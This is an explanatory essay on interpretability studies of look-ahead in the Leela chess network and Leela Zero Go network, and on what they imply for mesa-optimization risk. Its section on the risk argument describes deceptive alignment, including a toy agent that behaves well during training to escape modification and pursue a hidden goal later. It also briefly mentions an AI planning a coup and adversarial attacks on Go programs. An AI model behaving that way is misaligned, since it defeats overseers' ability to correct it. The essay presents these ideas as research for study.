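# Does look-ahead built from tactical patterns in chess and Go networks support or weaken mesa-optimization risk arguments?

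## The risk argument and the two kinds of look-ahead

Mesa-optimization is a possible outcome of machine learning in which training, itself a kind of search, produces a network that runs its own search. The inner search looks for options that score well by a standard stored inside the network. This matters to AI safety because developers don't write that standard themselves. Training shapes it indirectly, so it could differ from what they were training for.

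Chess and Go are convenient places to look for learned search because people already know what search looks like in these games. Human players and conventional chess programs work through moves, replies and further moves before choosing. In 2024 researchers reported that a neural network trained on chess represents specific future moves and uses them to choose the present one, which is what look-ahead means here. Some readers took this as early evidence of learned search. Others think the network has stored very many tactical patterns, each with its usual follow-up, and recalls the right one. It is not obvious whether the worry about inner objectives still applies if the second interpretation is correct.

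### How Leela chooses a move

The network belongs to Leela Chess Zero (Leela, or Lc0), a freely available chess engine based on DeepMind's AlphaZero. According to Lc0's *Alphazero Primer*, the network takes a position as input and returns a policy, which is a probability for each legal move, and a value, which is the expected result of the game. The part that produces the policy is the policy network. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines a version in which a forward pass, or one run from input to output, goes through 15 layers, and a hard position gets no more computation than an easy one.

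The full engine wraps this network in a tree search that programmers wrote by hand. The search repeats a loop. Starting from the current position, it follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet evaluated, runs the network there, and passes the value back up the path. At each branching it follows the move with the highest

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Here Q is the average value found below the move so far, P is the policy's probability for the move, N is the number of visits to it, N_total is the number of visits to the position above it, and c sets the weight of exploration. The second term is large for moves with a high probability and few visits, so early visits go to plausible moves and later visits go mostly to moves whose average value stays high. When the loop stops, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

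Those visit counts also supply the policy's training target. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe the procedure. The engine plays games against itself, and for each position in those games training pushes the policy toward the share of visits that each move received at the root of the tree. If a search of 800 visits spent 600 of them on one move, that move's target would be 0.75. The penalty is the cross-entropy, −Σ π(a) log p(a), where π(a) is the share of visits to move a and p(a) is the policy's probability for it. The penalty is smallest when the two distributions match. The value output has a different target, the final result of the game. (The network in the look-ahead experiments learned from searches that an earlier model had run, which Jenner and colleagues regard as a similar objective.)

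So the policy network learns to reproduce, in one pass, an answer that a search took many passes to reach. Training determines the answer but not how the network computes it. The network might have compressed the search into its layers, or it might recognise kinds of position in which a certain move tends to win. Without any external search, it plays well enough to hold a rating above 2600 on Lichess, an online chess site. The hand-written tree search is not evidence of mesa-optimization, because people built it deliberately. The dispute is about the computation inside the single pass.

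### The argument from learned optimization

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual statement of the risk. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans, strategies or the like for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The definition concerns a system's internal structure. A route planner that generates routes and ranks them by length is therefore an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer because the search for a way to do so was done by its designer, not by the cap.

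Training is also an optimizer, because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights for those that do well on a training objective, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. If the resulting network is itself an optimizer, they call it a mesa-optimizer and its objective the mesa-objective. The risk argument has the following steps.

1. Training may produce a mesa-optimizer, even where the developers never intended one.
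2. The mesa-objective may differ from the base objective.
3. In situations unlike those of training, the network may go on pursuing its mesa-objective competently.
4. The network may behave well during training for strategic reasons, so that it can pursue the mesa-objective later.

At the start of their argument, Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-coded search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search internally, given reasonable limits on computation. Leela's policy network is close to this case, which is why its inner workings are relevant to the argument.

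The possibility of a mismatch between objectives follows from how training selects. If one assumes that the mesa-optimizer finds the best policy for its own objective, the relationship is

θ* = argmax_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = argmax_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Training selects the weights θ by how well the policy π_θ scores on the base objective. The mesa-objective affects that choice only through the behaviour it produces, so training cannot distinguish two mesa-objectives that produce the same behaviour on the training data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a button that always lights a lamp ten seconds after it is pressed, in an environment with no other way to light the lamp. A system that maximizes lamp light and one that maximizes button presses will act identically there. Inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

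Strategic good behaviour, or deceptive alignment, requires much more. In a toy example from the same paper, an agent on a small grid has the base objective of reaching corner A and the mesa-objective of reaching corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and training can modify the agent after the first and second but not later. If the agent heads for B at once, training changes its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice, it avoids modification and can reach B in the remaining three runs. For deceptive alignment to arise outside the toy example, the paper proposes three conditions: the system must have an objective that extends across changes to its weights, it must model that training is selecting it for a particular objective, and it must expect the threat of modification to end.

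The parts of the risk argument depend on search to different degrees. The claim that training may produce a mesa-optimizer depends on both internal search and a represented objective, since the definition includes both. The claim that objectives may differ involves a represented objective but adds no further requirement for search. Deceptive alignment requires a represented long-term objective and some ability to weigh present behaviour against later opportunities. Competent pursuit of an objective in new situations is the exception. Hubinger and colleagues state it for mesa-optimizers, but an observer could in principle detect it from behaviour without examining the network's internals. They use a separate term, the behavioral objective, for whatever a system's behaviour appears to optimize, though they allow that even a brick has one in a trivial sense.

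The weak point in the argument appears in a footnote. *Risks from Learned Optimization* is ultimately concerned with optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. It assumes that a system that searches has enough structure for us to expect coherent objectives, but says it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them. Much of the later disagreement about chess networks comes down to this uncertainty. Finding a powerful network that doesn't search is good news if search is necessary for coherent objectives, but settles little if it isn't.

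### Failing, and succeeding at the wrong thing

Hubinger and colleagues use a maze to illustrate what can happen when an agent's situation changes after training. In training, the agent gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door is red. It then faces mazes where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It may go to the blue doors, as its developers hoped. It may instead navigate skilfully to the red objects, in which case, in the paper's words, "its capabilities might generalize while its objective does not." Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization. The agent may also fail to navigate the new mazes competently, which Hubinger and colleagues mention only in a footnote.

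Reward alone cannot distinguish the blundering agent from the one that collects red objects, since neither reaches a door, but the two failures are very different. Blunders don't lead toward any particular goal, and they become more common in harder mazes. An agent that heads for red objects is still skilled at getting around obstacles, but it uses that skill to pursue a goal nobody chose. Incompetence can do harm if a confused system controls something important. But the mesa-optimization argument is about systems that competently pursue the wrong goal, so a list of blunders is not evidence for it.

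Both kinds of failure can occur in chess. A network that gives up a knight for a checkmate that isn't there has failed through incompetence. A network would be playing skilfully toward the wrong goal if it tried to capture the enemy queen in every game, found its way past each new defence, and passed up checkmates to do it. A single bad move would rarely reveal which failure had occurred. Telling them apart would require many unfamiliar positions and some sign that the network's moves in them served a common purpose.

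### One knight move, explained twice

Jenner and colleagues use a puzzle that fits both explanations of look-ahead. Black's king is in the corner on h8. White has a queen that controls the neighbouring square g8, a rook on d4 and a knight on f4. White moves the knight to g6, which gives check and clears the rook's path along its row. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, which opens the h-file, the king's column. The rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. Sandmann and colleagues ran the policy network on this position and found that a single pass gives the knight move a probability of 70.65% and each of the other 38 legal moves less than 6%.

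The first explanation relies on motifs, recurring tactical patterns that a player or network recognises together with the moves that usually follow. This explanation comes from a discussion on LessWrong, a web forum where many AI safety researchers write, beneath Jenner's own post about the paper (2024), also titled *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A commenter called p.b. set it out in *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* and later argued the wider case in *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024).

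On this account, the network first learns that the knight move to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a queen or bishop covers g8, and a rook or queen is ready to reach the h-file. Early in training, it also proposes the move in positions where the combination fails. It then learns exceptions, so the move becomes unlikely when a black bishop on d2 can drop back to h6 and block the rook's check, or when a black knight on g2 guards h4, where the rook has to land. With enough examples, the network learns so many conditions for the motif that it is nearly always right, without playing the moves out. p.b. argues that the network could not find the move if the training data had never contained this motif.

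Search would work through the same position step by step. It generates candidate moves, including the knight move and a queen check on g8. It scores the queen check badly because the king can take the queen. After the knight move, it plays out the forced pawn capture and tries the rook on h4. It then checks the possible replies and finds that the king has no flight square and that no piece can take the rook or block the check. The line therefore ends in checkmate and beats the others. If the black bishop is added on d2, with a clear diagonal to h6, the search finds that the bishop can block the rook's check and rejects the line, even if no training game contained that defence. It needs only general facts, such as how bishops move and that an interposed piece stops a check.

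The two accounts therefore make the same prediction for the ordinary puzzle but different predictions for exceptions that were absent from training. A motif with good exceptions has to include information about h4, because the pattern works only if the rook can land there safely. Experiments that damage this information inside the network are hard to interpret, since the answer should get worse on either account. In p.b.'s view, the accounts differ on how the information got there.

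p.b. proposed a thought experiment that would pull them apart. Train a network to give two outputs, the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate, and remove one motif from the checkmate examples while leaving it in the move examples. A network that plays its own predicted moves forward and inspects the result should still announce the checkmate. One that relies on patterns has never seen this pattern linked to checkmate and should miss it. Jenner was less sure that the result would be so clean. For a narrow motif he expected the checkmate output to generalize anyway, particularly if the two outputs shared most of the network beneath them.

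His broader objection was that motif and search lie on a continuous spectrum. A network could learn the bishop's defence for these exact squares, for rook checkmates anywhere on the h-file, for all rook checkmates, for bishop checkmates too, or even for a rook that traps a queen instead of a king. Pure tree search with no heuristics lies far along the spectrum, but he expects no real network to reach it, and humans don't use it either. He guessed that Leela sits somewhere in the middle. p.b. answered that the argument doesn't need a sharp boundary, only a part of the spectrum that is plainly pattern recognition and would still produce the same experimental results. That reply seems right, but it shows only that the motif reading is possible, not how far along the spectrum Leela lies.

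Jenner also separates look-ahead from search, and on this point the two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. For him, search involves comparing several lines of play. His team's experiments used positions with one clearly best line and did not test whether the network compares lines. A network that followed a single promising line and, on finding it bad, fell back on a safe-looking move by rule of thumb would be looking ahead but hardly searching. Jenner strongly suspects, from anecdotal evidence, that Leela does sometimes compare lines. Even then, he notes, it could do so with chess-specific rules and without representing the objective of winning anywhere, whereas safety researchers interested in learned search usually care about a compact objective that could be swapped for another.

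### If the look-ahead is a motif library

Suppose p.b. is broadly right that Leela's look-ahead comes from a motif library, meaning a large learned stock of motifs, each with its own conditions, with no general search procedure behind them. How would that affect the mesa-optimization argument?

One answer is that look-ahead built from patterns weakens the argument, because a network that applies learned patterns has neither the search nor the represented objective that define a mesa-optimizer. Another is that it strengthens the argument, because motifs that reach several moves ahead are a step toward general search, which further training or larger networks may produce. A third is that the risk is largely unchanged, because a broad enough set of heuristics could steer competently toward an unintended end without search.

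## What experiments on chess and Go networks have found

Researchers who altered the internal state of Leela, a chess network, found clear signs of look-ahead. Tests of its behaviour look less impressive, because Leela often picks a winning move while its estimate of its chance of winning stays low. The results conflict less than they seem to, since the two kinds of test measure different things.

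### Future moves inside Leela

Leela's policy network is a transformer, the design behind most language models, but it processes the 64 squares of the board instead of a string of words. Each square has a list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Each layer also has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. The network scores a move using only the final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues guessed that it might also store future moves on the squares they involve.

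To test whether Leela looks ahead, Jenner and colleagues needed positions in which looking ahead was likely to matter. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles and used a much smaller chess network to help filter them (390,000 parameters, or adjustable weights, against Leela's 109 million). They kept a puzzle only if the small network gave each of the solver's moves at most 10% probability, Leela gave each of those moves at least 50%, and the small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%. The last two conditions ensured that there was a single future line to look for. About 22,500 puzzles (2.5%) remained. The results therefore describe Leela in sharp tactical positions that a weak network fails to solve. In the comments on his post, Jenner says that, anecdotally, the same mechanisms are much less prevalent in random positions.

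The team mainly used activation patching. They made a slightly altered copy of each puzzle by adding a pawn, removing one or moving another piece, so that the winning move no longer worked. They picked alterations that changed Leela's answer but hardly affected the small network's. Then they ran Leela on the original puzzle, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the winning move's probability fell, that square was carrying information that Leela's answer depended on.

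In the knight puzzle described earlier, White's first move is to g6 and the rook gives checkmate on h4. Jenner and colleagues call the rook move the third move because they count both players' turns. In the early layers, patching has the largest effect on the altered square. In the middle layers, h4 becomes important. In the last layers, the largest effect is on g6, where the network reads off its answer.

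The pattern holds across the puzzle set. Patching the third move's landing square at layer 10 lowers the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a move's probability from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the 61 less obvious squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

Information on h4 can affect the first move only if it reaches g6, and one attention head, L12H12 (the twelfth head in the twelfth layer), seems to carry much of it there. Like every head, it has 4,096 weights, one for each ordered pair of squares, which set how much information one square receives from another. Jenner and colleagues zeroed only the weight that lets the first move's landing square receive information from the third's. In more than 10% of puzzles, this lowered the first move's log odds by over 1.5, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights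 together had a much smaller effect.

Other heads follow the movement of particular pieces. The team identified 22 whose weights resemble knight moves, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. When the third move was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from moving information out of the square where the rook would land. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela seems to use these heads to compute what the rook would do after it arrived.

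The team also trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a piece of information out of a network's activations. For each square y it computes

score(y) = h_yᵀ M h_t + c

where h_y is the list of activations on that square, h_t is the list on the first move's landing square, and training sets M and c. The square with the highest score is the probe's guess for where the third move will land. After layer 12 the guess is right 92% of the time. The same kind of probe on an untrained copy of Leela manages 15%, so the probe isn't doing all the work itself.

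All of this is good evidence for look-ahead, but much weaker evidence against motifs. As p.b. argued, a well-developed motif also needs to include whether the rook can land on h4. The results for attention heads that follow piece movement come closest to showing something more general, since those heads work in many kinds of position. Jenner gives the attention results as his main reason to believe in shared mechanisms. p.b. accepts that Leela has general circuits for working out whether a piece can reach a square. The two disagree about whether Leela also has a general procedure for combining such facts that would work on combinations that were new to it.

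Some details suggest that the look-ahead is specialised. In 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% before filtering, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the solver has sacrificed a piece there. When the reply lands elsewhere, most of the effects shrink, and the special weight in L12H12 matters less than the rest of the head. The patching results also show little sign of the opponent's reply, which a procedure that plays the line out one move at a time should need. However, Jenner and colleagues point out that the reply is usually obvious in these puzzles, and that losing that information would not make the first move look worse.

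Jenner described other gaps in the evidence to Daniel Filan in *38.3 - Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. The effects are often large, but some puzzles show none. Removing the information that the probe reads harms Leela's play, but so do random changes to the activations. The team also had no experiment in which adding a different future move made Leela switch to the corresponding plan. Such a switch would have been stronger evidence than worse play, because many kinds of interference can spoil a good move but few should produce another sensible one.

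### Longer lines and competing lines

If Leela has a reusable way of looking ahead, the same mechanism should appear for moves further ahead and in more than one line of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested both predictions. It reused the earlier puzzles and added 2,200 with seven-move solutions, again counting both sides' moves. Patching the fifth move's landing square usually had a noticeable effect, though its size varied greatly. The seventh move was close to the limit, since patching its landing square had a small effect and a probe located that square only slightly better in Leela than in an untrained network.

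Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The attention head L12H12 is most active when the opponent captures on the square where the solver just moved and the solver's next move lands somewhere else. It responds to this pattern whether it occurs at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. So the network doesn't seem to learn the pattern separately for each depth, which is some evidence for a general mechanism. But a few groups of puzzles did not fit the rule, and the mechanism appears to depend on the type of tactic.

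For example, if the solver's next move recaptures on the square where the opponent has just landed, L12H12 carries almost no information back. If all three moves land on one square, two heads in layer 11 matter more. For some geometries, no single head stands out. L12H12 also has a larger role in lines that end in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, has a larger role in longer lines that don't. There is little reason to expect a general search to divide its work this way. The division makes more sense if Leela learned families of tactics, with parts that it can reuse at different depths within a family. Cruz says that his methods cannot separate true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

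To test whether Leela considers competing lines, Cruz narrowed about four million Lichess puzzles to 609. In each puzzle, Leela gave a probability of at least 30% to each of two first moves, which began lines A and B, and predicted how each line would continue with fairly high confidence. Neither line involved checkmate. Damaging the information on the square where B's later move would land often raised the probability of A's first move, and damaging the corresponding square for A often raised the probability of B's first move. Cruz concludes that Leela considers several lines.

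This suggests that the network represents both futures, but it doesn't show that the network compares them. Leela's move probabilities must add up to one, so weakening one of two leading moves tends to strengthen the other. Two separate motifs, each raising the score of its own first move, could produce the same result. Cruz also found that L12H12 handled the two lines independently. The groups in his published plots are small, at 36 to 111 puzzles each, and in half or more of the puzzles Leela already clearly preferred one move.

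Jenner told Filan that he and his colleagues had informally tried a related test on a few puzzles in which either of two first moves led to checkmate. Interfering with one of the moves left Leela's estimate of winning high, but interfering with both lowered it by more than the separate effects would suggest. The estimate behaved as if it depended on one mate *or* the other being available. This looks more like a comparison of moves than Cruz's result does, because a win estimate doesn't have to divide a fixed total between moves. However, two motifs that each signal a win could also produce this "or" pattern. The team never found a way to run the test on many puzzles and left it out of their paper.

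Cruz looked for puzzles with two different first moves that each force mate on the following move, in the geometry L12H12 favours. He found none in the Lichess collection, so he made some by hand. Even in relatively simple ones, Leela sometimes played neither mate. The motif account predicts failure on unfamiliar combinations, but in one of these failures L12H12 was still drawing information from the right squares, though only weakly. When Cruz changed the position to discourage the rook moves that Leela had preferred, it chose a mate. Part of the look-ahead was evidently working in the position where Leela had gone wrong.

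### Choosing the move without expecting the win

p.b. approached the question from the outside. Like the imagined network in the thought experiment about removing a motif, Leela has two outputs, the policy and the estimate of the result, and they share most of its layers. If Leela picks the first move of a combination because it has found the mate at the end, the estimate should show that it is winning.

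p.b. used composed chess problems, which people invent as puzzles instead of taking from games. The positions tend to be strange, so stored patterns should help less. A German association for chess composition supplied 193,704 problems, of which 54,424 used the normal rules and passed a check with the chess engine Stockfish. In many of these, White wins whatever it plays and the difficulty is winning quickly, which Leela's training doesn't require. p.b. therefore kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, of which 1,274 were checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

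Leela found the first move in slightly more than half of the checkmate problems. White was winning in all of them, but Leela's win estimates averaged only around 40% on the problems it solved and around 30% on those it missed. Longer mates did not lower the estimate, and Leela solved them more often than short ones. Where White was far behind in material, the average estimate fell to about zero even when Leela had chosen the winning move, whereas someone who had calculated the mate would ignore the missing pieces.

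p.b. concluded that calculation cannot account for a substantial part of Leela's skill at puzzles. The result for depth is the least convincing part of the case. As p.b. notes, composers of short problems have fewer later moves to be clever with and so may put the surprise into the first one, which would make short problems harder to guess. p.b. also accepts that the results fit a mixture of mostly pattern recognition with some look-ahead, and says they barely changed a view already held.

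Jenner replied that the problems are too hard for this purpose. He suspects that Leela gets many first moves right partly by luck, because the move looks natural even if the network has not found why it works. To avoid such cases, his team had discarded puzzles that the small network could solve. p.b. had considered the same filter but expected the opposite complaint, that puzzles chosen because one network fails on them would naturally make a larger network look bad too.

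Jenner's explanation seems plausible, but if he is right, Leela often finds the winning move in unfamiliar positions without working out why it wins. That is evidence against a powerful general search, but not against a shallow one that can't look far enough ahead to solve hard problems. Jenner accepts that look-ahead may contribute only a small part of Leela's strength, so he and p.b. nearly agree on this point.

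### Correct moves that Leela abandons

Another possibility is that Leela computes the right answer and then fails to use it. Sandmann and colleagues looked for this by reading out the move Leela would choose if it stopped after each layer. Their method, an extension of the logit lens, leaves out everything the later layers would add and sends the activations straight to the network's output stage. Playing strength rises quickly in the first layers, levels off in the middle, then climbs steeply from about layer 11, near where the look-ahead experiments found information passing back to the first move.

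In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the final one. Using filters like those of Jenner's team, Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. The solution involves a sacrifice in 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68.3% Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one, neither a check nor a capture. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate, and about half of those take only two moves.

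The network still showed internal signs of look-ahead on puzzles it failed to solve. The third move's landing square was again unusually important, and a probe identified it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles. Zeroing the one weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. In most of these puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the error arises mainly in the final part of the last layer.

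Sandmann and colleagues attribute the forgotten puzzles to a learned preference for safety. They measured how strongly each layer's policy favoured moves that changed features such as king safety and threats, and found that the policy becomes more cautious in the late layers. They then added a fixed adjustment to the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight Leela gives to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 more but failed 129 that Leela had previously solved.

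That is persuasive evidence that caution causes many of the failures, but it doesn't show that Leela had calculated 71.7% of the solutions. The winning move is a check, a capture or a sacrifice in 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, so making Leela more aggressive would find some answers by luck. In the general set, the same adjustment also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had got right. Sandmann and colleagues tested this objection and found that the threat features worked better than their connection with checks and captures would predict, so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A similar doubt applies to the intermediate layers. In one case the winning move is a queen capture that already has 62.9% after the first layer, which looks more like a general tendency to take pieces than a calculated mate.

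The overrides also suggest that the result of look-ahead is one influence among several on Leela's move, and that a general preference can outweigh it. A procedure that compared lines by their outcomes and played the best one would not pass up a forced mate for a quiet, safer-looking move, because a forced mate outweighs every other consideration in chess. Leela's way of choosing moves therefore looks more like competing rules than a search. The look-ahead part might still be fairly general, however, and a wrong move does not prove that the network failed to find the right one. The same caution applies to Leela's failures in p.b.'s problems and in Cruz's handmade positions.

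Sandmann and colleagues tested the forgotten puzzles with the search that supplies Leela's training targets, and it gave the winning move 93.1% of its visits on average. Had these positions come up in training, the targets would have strongly favoured the solution, so the training objective doesn't explain the forgetting.

Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela an easier task than p.b. did, which may explain why one of their results seems to contradict p.b. They made each move on the board and then ran the network on the new position, which did one step of the look-ahead for it, whereas p.b. ran it on the position before the move. In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, they found that Leela's win estimate is higher after the correct move than after the move it chose, which might suggest that the network recognises the win.

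Their worked examples show how much difference that step makes. In a puzzle where a queen sacrifice leads to mate along the back row, Leela gives the player to move a 12.3% chance of winning, and 100% once the sacrifice has been played. The estimate rises from 8.3% to 99.3% in another puzzle where a queen sacrifice forces mate, and from 4.5% to 97.9% in a third where a rook sacrifice wins material. So Leela can evaluate the resulting positions very well without having taken them into account when evaluating the current one. These examples agree with p.b.'s finding, and they come from puzzles that survived a filter like Jenner's. However, they are only a few cases, and Leela chose the wrong move in each. Leela's estimates before the first move, across the puzzles it solves, would be a better test of Jenner's reply.

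### How a Go network judges ladders

In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. In a ladder, the attacker threatens to capture a chain of stones on every move, and the defender has to extend it by one stone each time, so the chase zigzags across the board. At the edge, the defender runs out of space and loses the whole chain. If the defender already has a stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, the chain can escape. The sequence may be long but involves almost no choices, so a program can find the result by playing it out.

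Haoxing Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, studied how Leela Zero handles ladders without external search. Leela Zero is a 40-layer Go network whose policy, like Leela's, is trained to predict the result of a search. Du had expected crisp algorithms to be more likely in Go than in chess, because Go has only one kind of piece and the same shapes recur all over the board. She made 50 pairs of positions that differed in whether there was a ladder breaker. Leela Zero gave the move that continues the ladder an average probability of 39.7% without a breaker and 3.4% with one, so it clearly distinguishes the two cases.

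Du used patching to trace most of this judgement to a very small part of the network. Each layer has 256 channels, and a channel holds one number for every point on the board. Copying a single channel, number 118, from the breaker position into the other position in only the first five layers accounted for 79.9% of the change in the move's log probability. The next most important channel accounted for 15.7%. Information in this network can travel at most two points per layer in any direction, and in Du's example the judgement forms about as soon as information about the breaker could have reached the start of the ladder.

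She concluded that Leela Zero uses simple heuristics here and does not search internally. The early judgement supports this, but not conclusively, because a network could conceivably follow several steps of a ladder in one layer. Another observation seems stronger. When Du moved a stone so that the position no longer contained a ladder, channel 118 looked almost the same. It seems to register a stone in a certain direction whether or not there is a chase to play out. The network also has separate mechanisms for ladders running in each of the four diagonal directions. (Its design does not build in the symmetry of the board, so even a general method might have needed four copies.)

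Du examined only one direction in detail and used only the simplest kind of breaker, a single stone in the path. Her attempt to trace how channel 118 gets its information involved 154 combinations of layer and channel and recovered only 31.5% of the ladder judgement. She also found channels that looked as if they were playing out the ladder but had no causal role. Being able to read a future move out of a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it, so the chess findings rest mainly on the patching results.

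There seems to be no later study of internal look-ahead in a Go network, but other evidence points toward heuristics. An expert Go player commenting on Du's post writes that Leela Zero sometimes miscounts the liberties of large groups. Liberties are the empty points next to a group of stones, and they determine how close it is to capture. The commenter infers that such networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that nearly always work but fail in rare shapes, and reports finding the same misjudgements in four independently trained systems. Researchers have also trained an opponent to exploit this kind of weakness in KataGo, a leading Go program. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, reports that the attack also works on two other systems without further training, although it won only 3.5% of games against one of them, ELF OpenGo. These failures occurred even with external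 search, so they are better evidence about gaps in the networks' judgement than about look-ahead.

### Tests that could separate motifs from search

Jenner and p.b. disagree about what lies between a motif and a search. A pattern recogniser improves by storing more patterns, whereas a search procedure can manage with less stored knowledge. p.b. therefore expects a network that moves toward search during training to begin, at some point, discarding patterns and replacing them with an algorithm. This happens in some toy tasks, where a network first memorises answers and later switches to a general rule, an effect called grokking. p.b. thinks it does not happen in Leela.

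Jenner sees no reason to expect a special turning point. His scale runs from a table that lists a move for every position to a brute-force search with no heuristics, and any step away from the table reduces the amount to store. He places Leela between the two but guesses that most of its parameters hold knowledge and patterns, not a crisp algorithm. The factual disagreement is thus fairly small, and measuring how far Leela's look-ahead generalises would be more useful than trying to put it into one of two classes.

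A thought experiment by p.b. would remove a motif from the checkmate examples and measure how often the network still signals the mate when that motif appears. p.b. expects a rate near zero. Jenner thinks the network would generalize to a narrow missing motif, but is less sure about a broad one, such as every mate along the back row, or about a network whose two outputs share little computation.

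A better design would address those reservations by training several networks, removing a wider family of mates from the training data each time, and varying how much computation the outputs share. If a network still predicted mates from a family that had been removed entirely, motifs would be hard to use as an explanation. If it missed mates when only a narrow motif had been removed, that would be strong evidence against general look-ahead. The main obstacle is that the test requires control over the training data and networks trained from scratch, so it cannot use the existing Leela. The experimenter would also have to find and remove each motif's mirror images and close variants.

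p.b.'s other proposal would start from Leela as it is. In a helpmate, Black and White cooperate to get Black checkmated within a set number of moves. The pieces move normally, but the opponent no longer tries to escape. A general look-ahead procedure would need a new assumption about the replies and could otherwise keep working, while many motifs about forcing an unwilling opponent would lose their value. After some further training on helpmates, a network with the general procedure should therefore improve much faster than one that relies on motifs.

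Jenner also expects Leela to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but mostly because of existing abilities that are closer to pattern recognition than to search, such as recognizing how pieces move and which squares a king can reach. p.b. admits that the result would be difficult to interpret. A fairer comparison would use a network with similar basic knowledge of the pieces but little experience of tactics. Repeating the patching experiments after the extra training could also show whether Leela solves helpmates through the same heads that carry future moves in ordinary puzzles.

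## The case that motif look-ahead weakens the risk argument

If further tests showed that Leela looks ahead with a library of motifs, as p.b. suggests, someone could find this reassuring for three reasons. A library of motifs contains no objective, so the network would have no goal that could differ from the one its developers wanted. In positions unlike its training data, the motifs would misfire and the network would blunder, whereas a mesa-optimizer might competently pursue the wrong goal. And because such a network improves by collecting more motifs, its abilities should grow gradually and unevenly, which would give people time to notice a problem. This safety argument isn't from p.b., whose posts are about how Leela works.

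### A network with nothing that represents winning

A mesa-optimizer is defined by an internal search and a represented objective, and a motif library has neither. In the knight puzzle, the motif links certain features of the position to a high score for one move. Training strengthened that link because the move tends to lead to checkmate, but the network can apply the link without representing checkmate or winning.

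Later steps of the risk argument would then fail as well, because they assume the network has a mesa-objective. Without one, the network would have no objective that could differ from the training objective, and no later goal that could be a reason to behave well now.

Leela's estimate of the result looks something like an objective, and the full engine's tree search uses it to compare moves. Within a single pass, though, the network doesn't feed the estimate into the move probabilities. The estimate and the move probabilities also often disagreed in p.b.'s composed problems. Such disagreement should be rare if Leela chose moves by how much they improved the estimate. Some other internal standard could still guide the choice without showing up in either output.

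Jenner also thinks it quite unlikely that Leela contains a search with an explicit, compact objective, though his team did not look for one. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, his post about the project, he attributes about 10% of his motivation to getting a real example of learned search to study, and another 10% to finding out whether learned search arises naturally. These aims excited him less from the start because the usual safety reasons for studying learned search apply to search with an explicit, compact objective, which he did not expect to find. He calls the results scientifically interesting but only mildly useful for AI safety.

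That judgement is about relevance and doesn't imply that AI is safer than people thought. Jenner also softened it in the comments. One reader suggested that if the methods worked on future planning systems, researchers could read out the later actions that justify an AI's present one, and so discover that it was planning a coup, whether or not it had an explicit objective. Jenner agreed that explicit objectives might matter less than his post implied. But he doubted that the methods would transfer easily, partly because chess has very simple states and actions and strong engines can supply the correct reason for a move.

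Jenner also doesn't think his team's results would show whether Leela is aiming to win or pursuing something else that usually coincides with winning. The absence of an objective is therefore a prediction of the motif account, not an experimental finding.

Even if the prediction is right, it shows only that Leela doesn't meet the definition of a mesa-optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues left open whether a system can have a coherent objective without search. If it can, a network that isn't a mesa-optimizer could still behave as though it had a goal.

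### Local rules in Othello and arithmetic

The motif account of Leela is more believable if other networks also use many local rules where a short general method exists. Researchers have found something like this, called a bag of heuristics, in a board-game network and in language models.

Othello-GPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that learned to predict legal moves in Othello from records of random games. A legal move places a disc on an empty square at one end of a straight line of the opponent's discs, with one of the player's own discs at the other end. Researchers who examined the network in 2024 found neurons that respond to particular arrangements in particular places on the board, whereas a programmer would write the rule once and apply it to every square. There are 1,036 such arrangements that make some move legal, and neurons in three of the network's eight layers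 identified about three quarters of them almost perfectly.

The network also uses unreliable rules to work out who owns each disc. Under one rule, if B4 and C4 are occupied, a move to A4 shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 toward one player. This rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers correct the record. The network's top-ranked move is illegal about once in 10,000 cases, a mistake that a program with the proper rule would never make.

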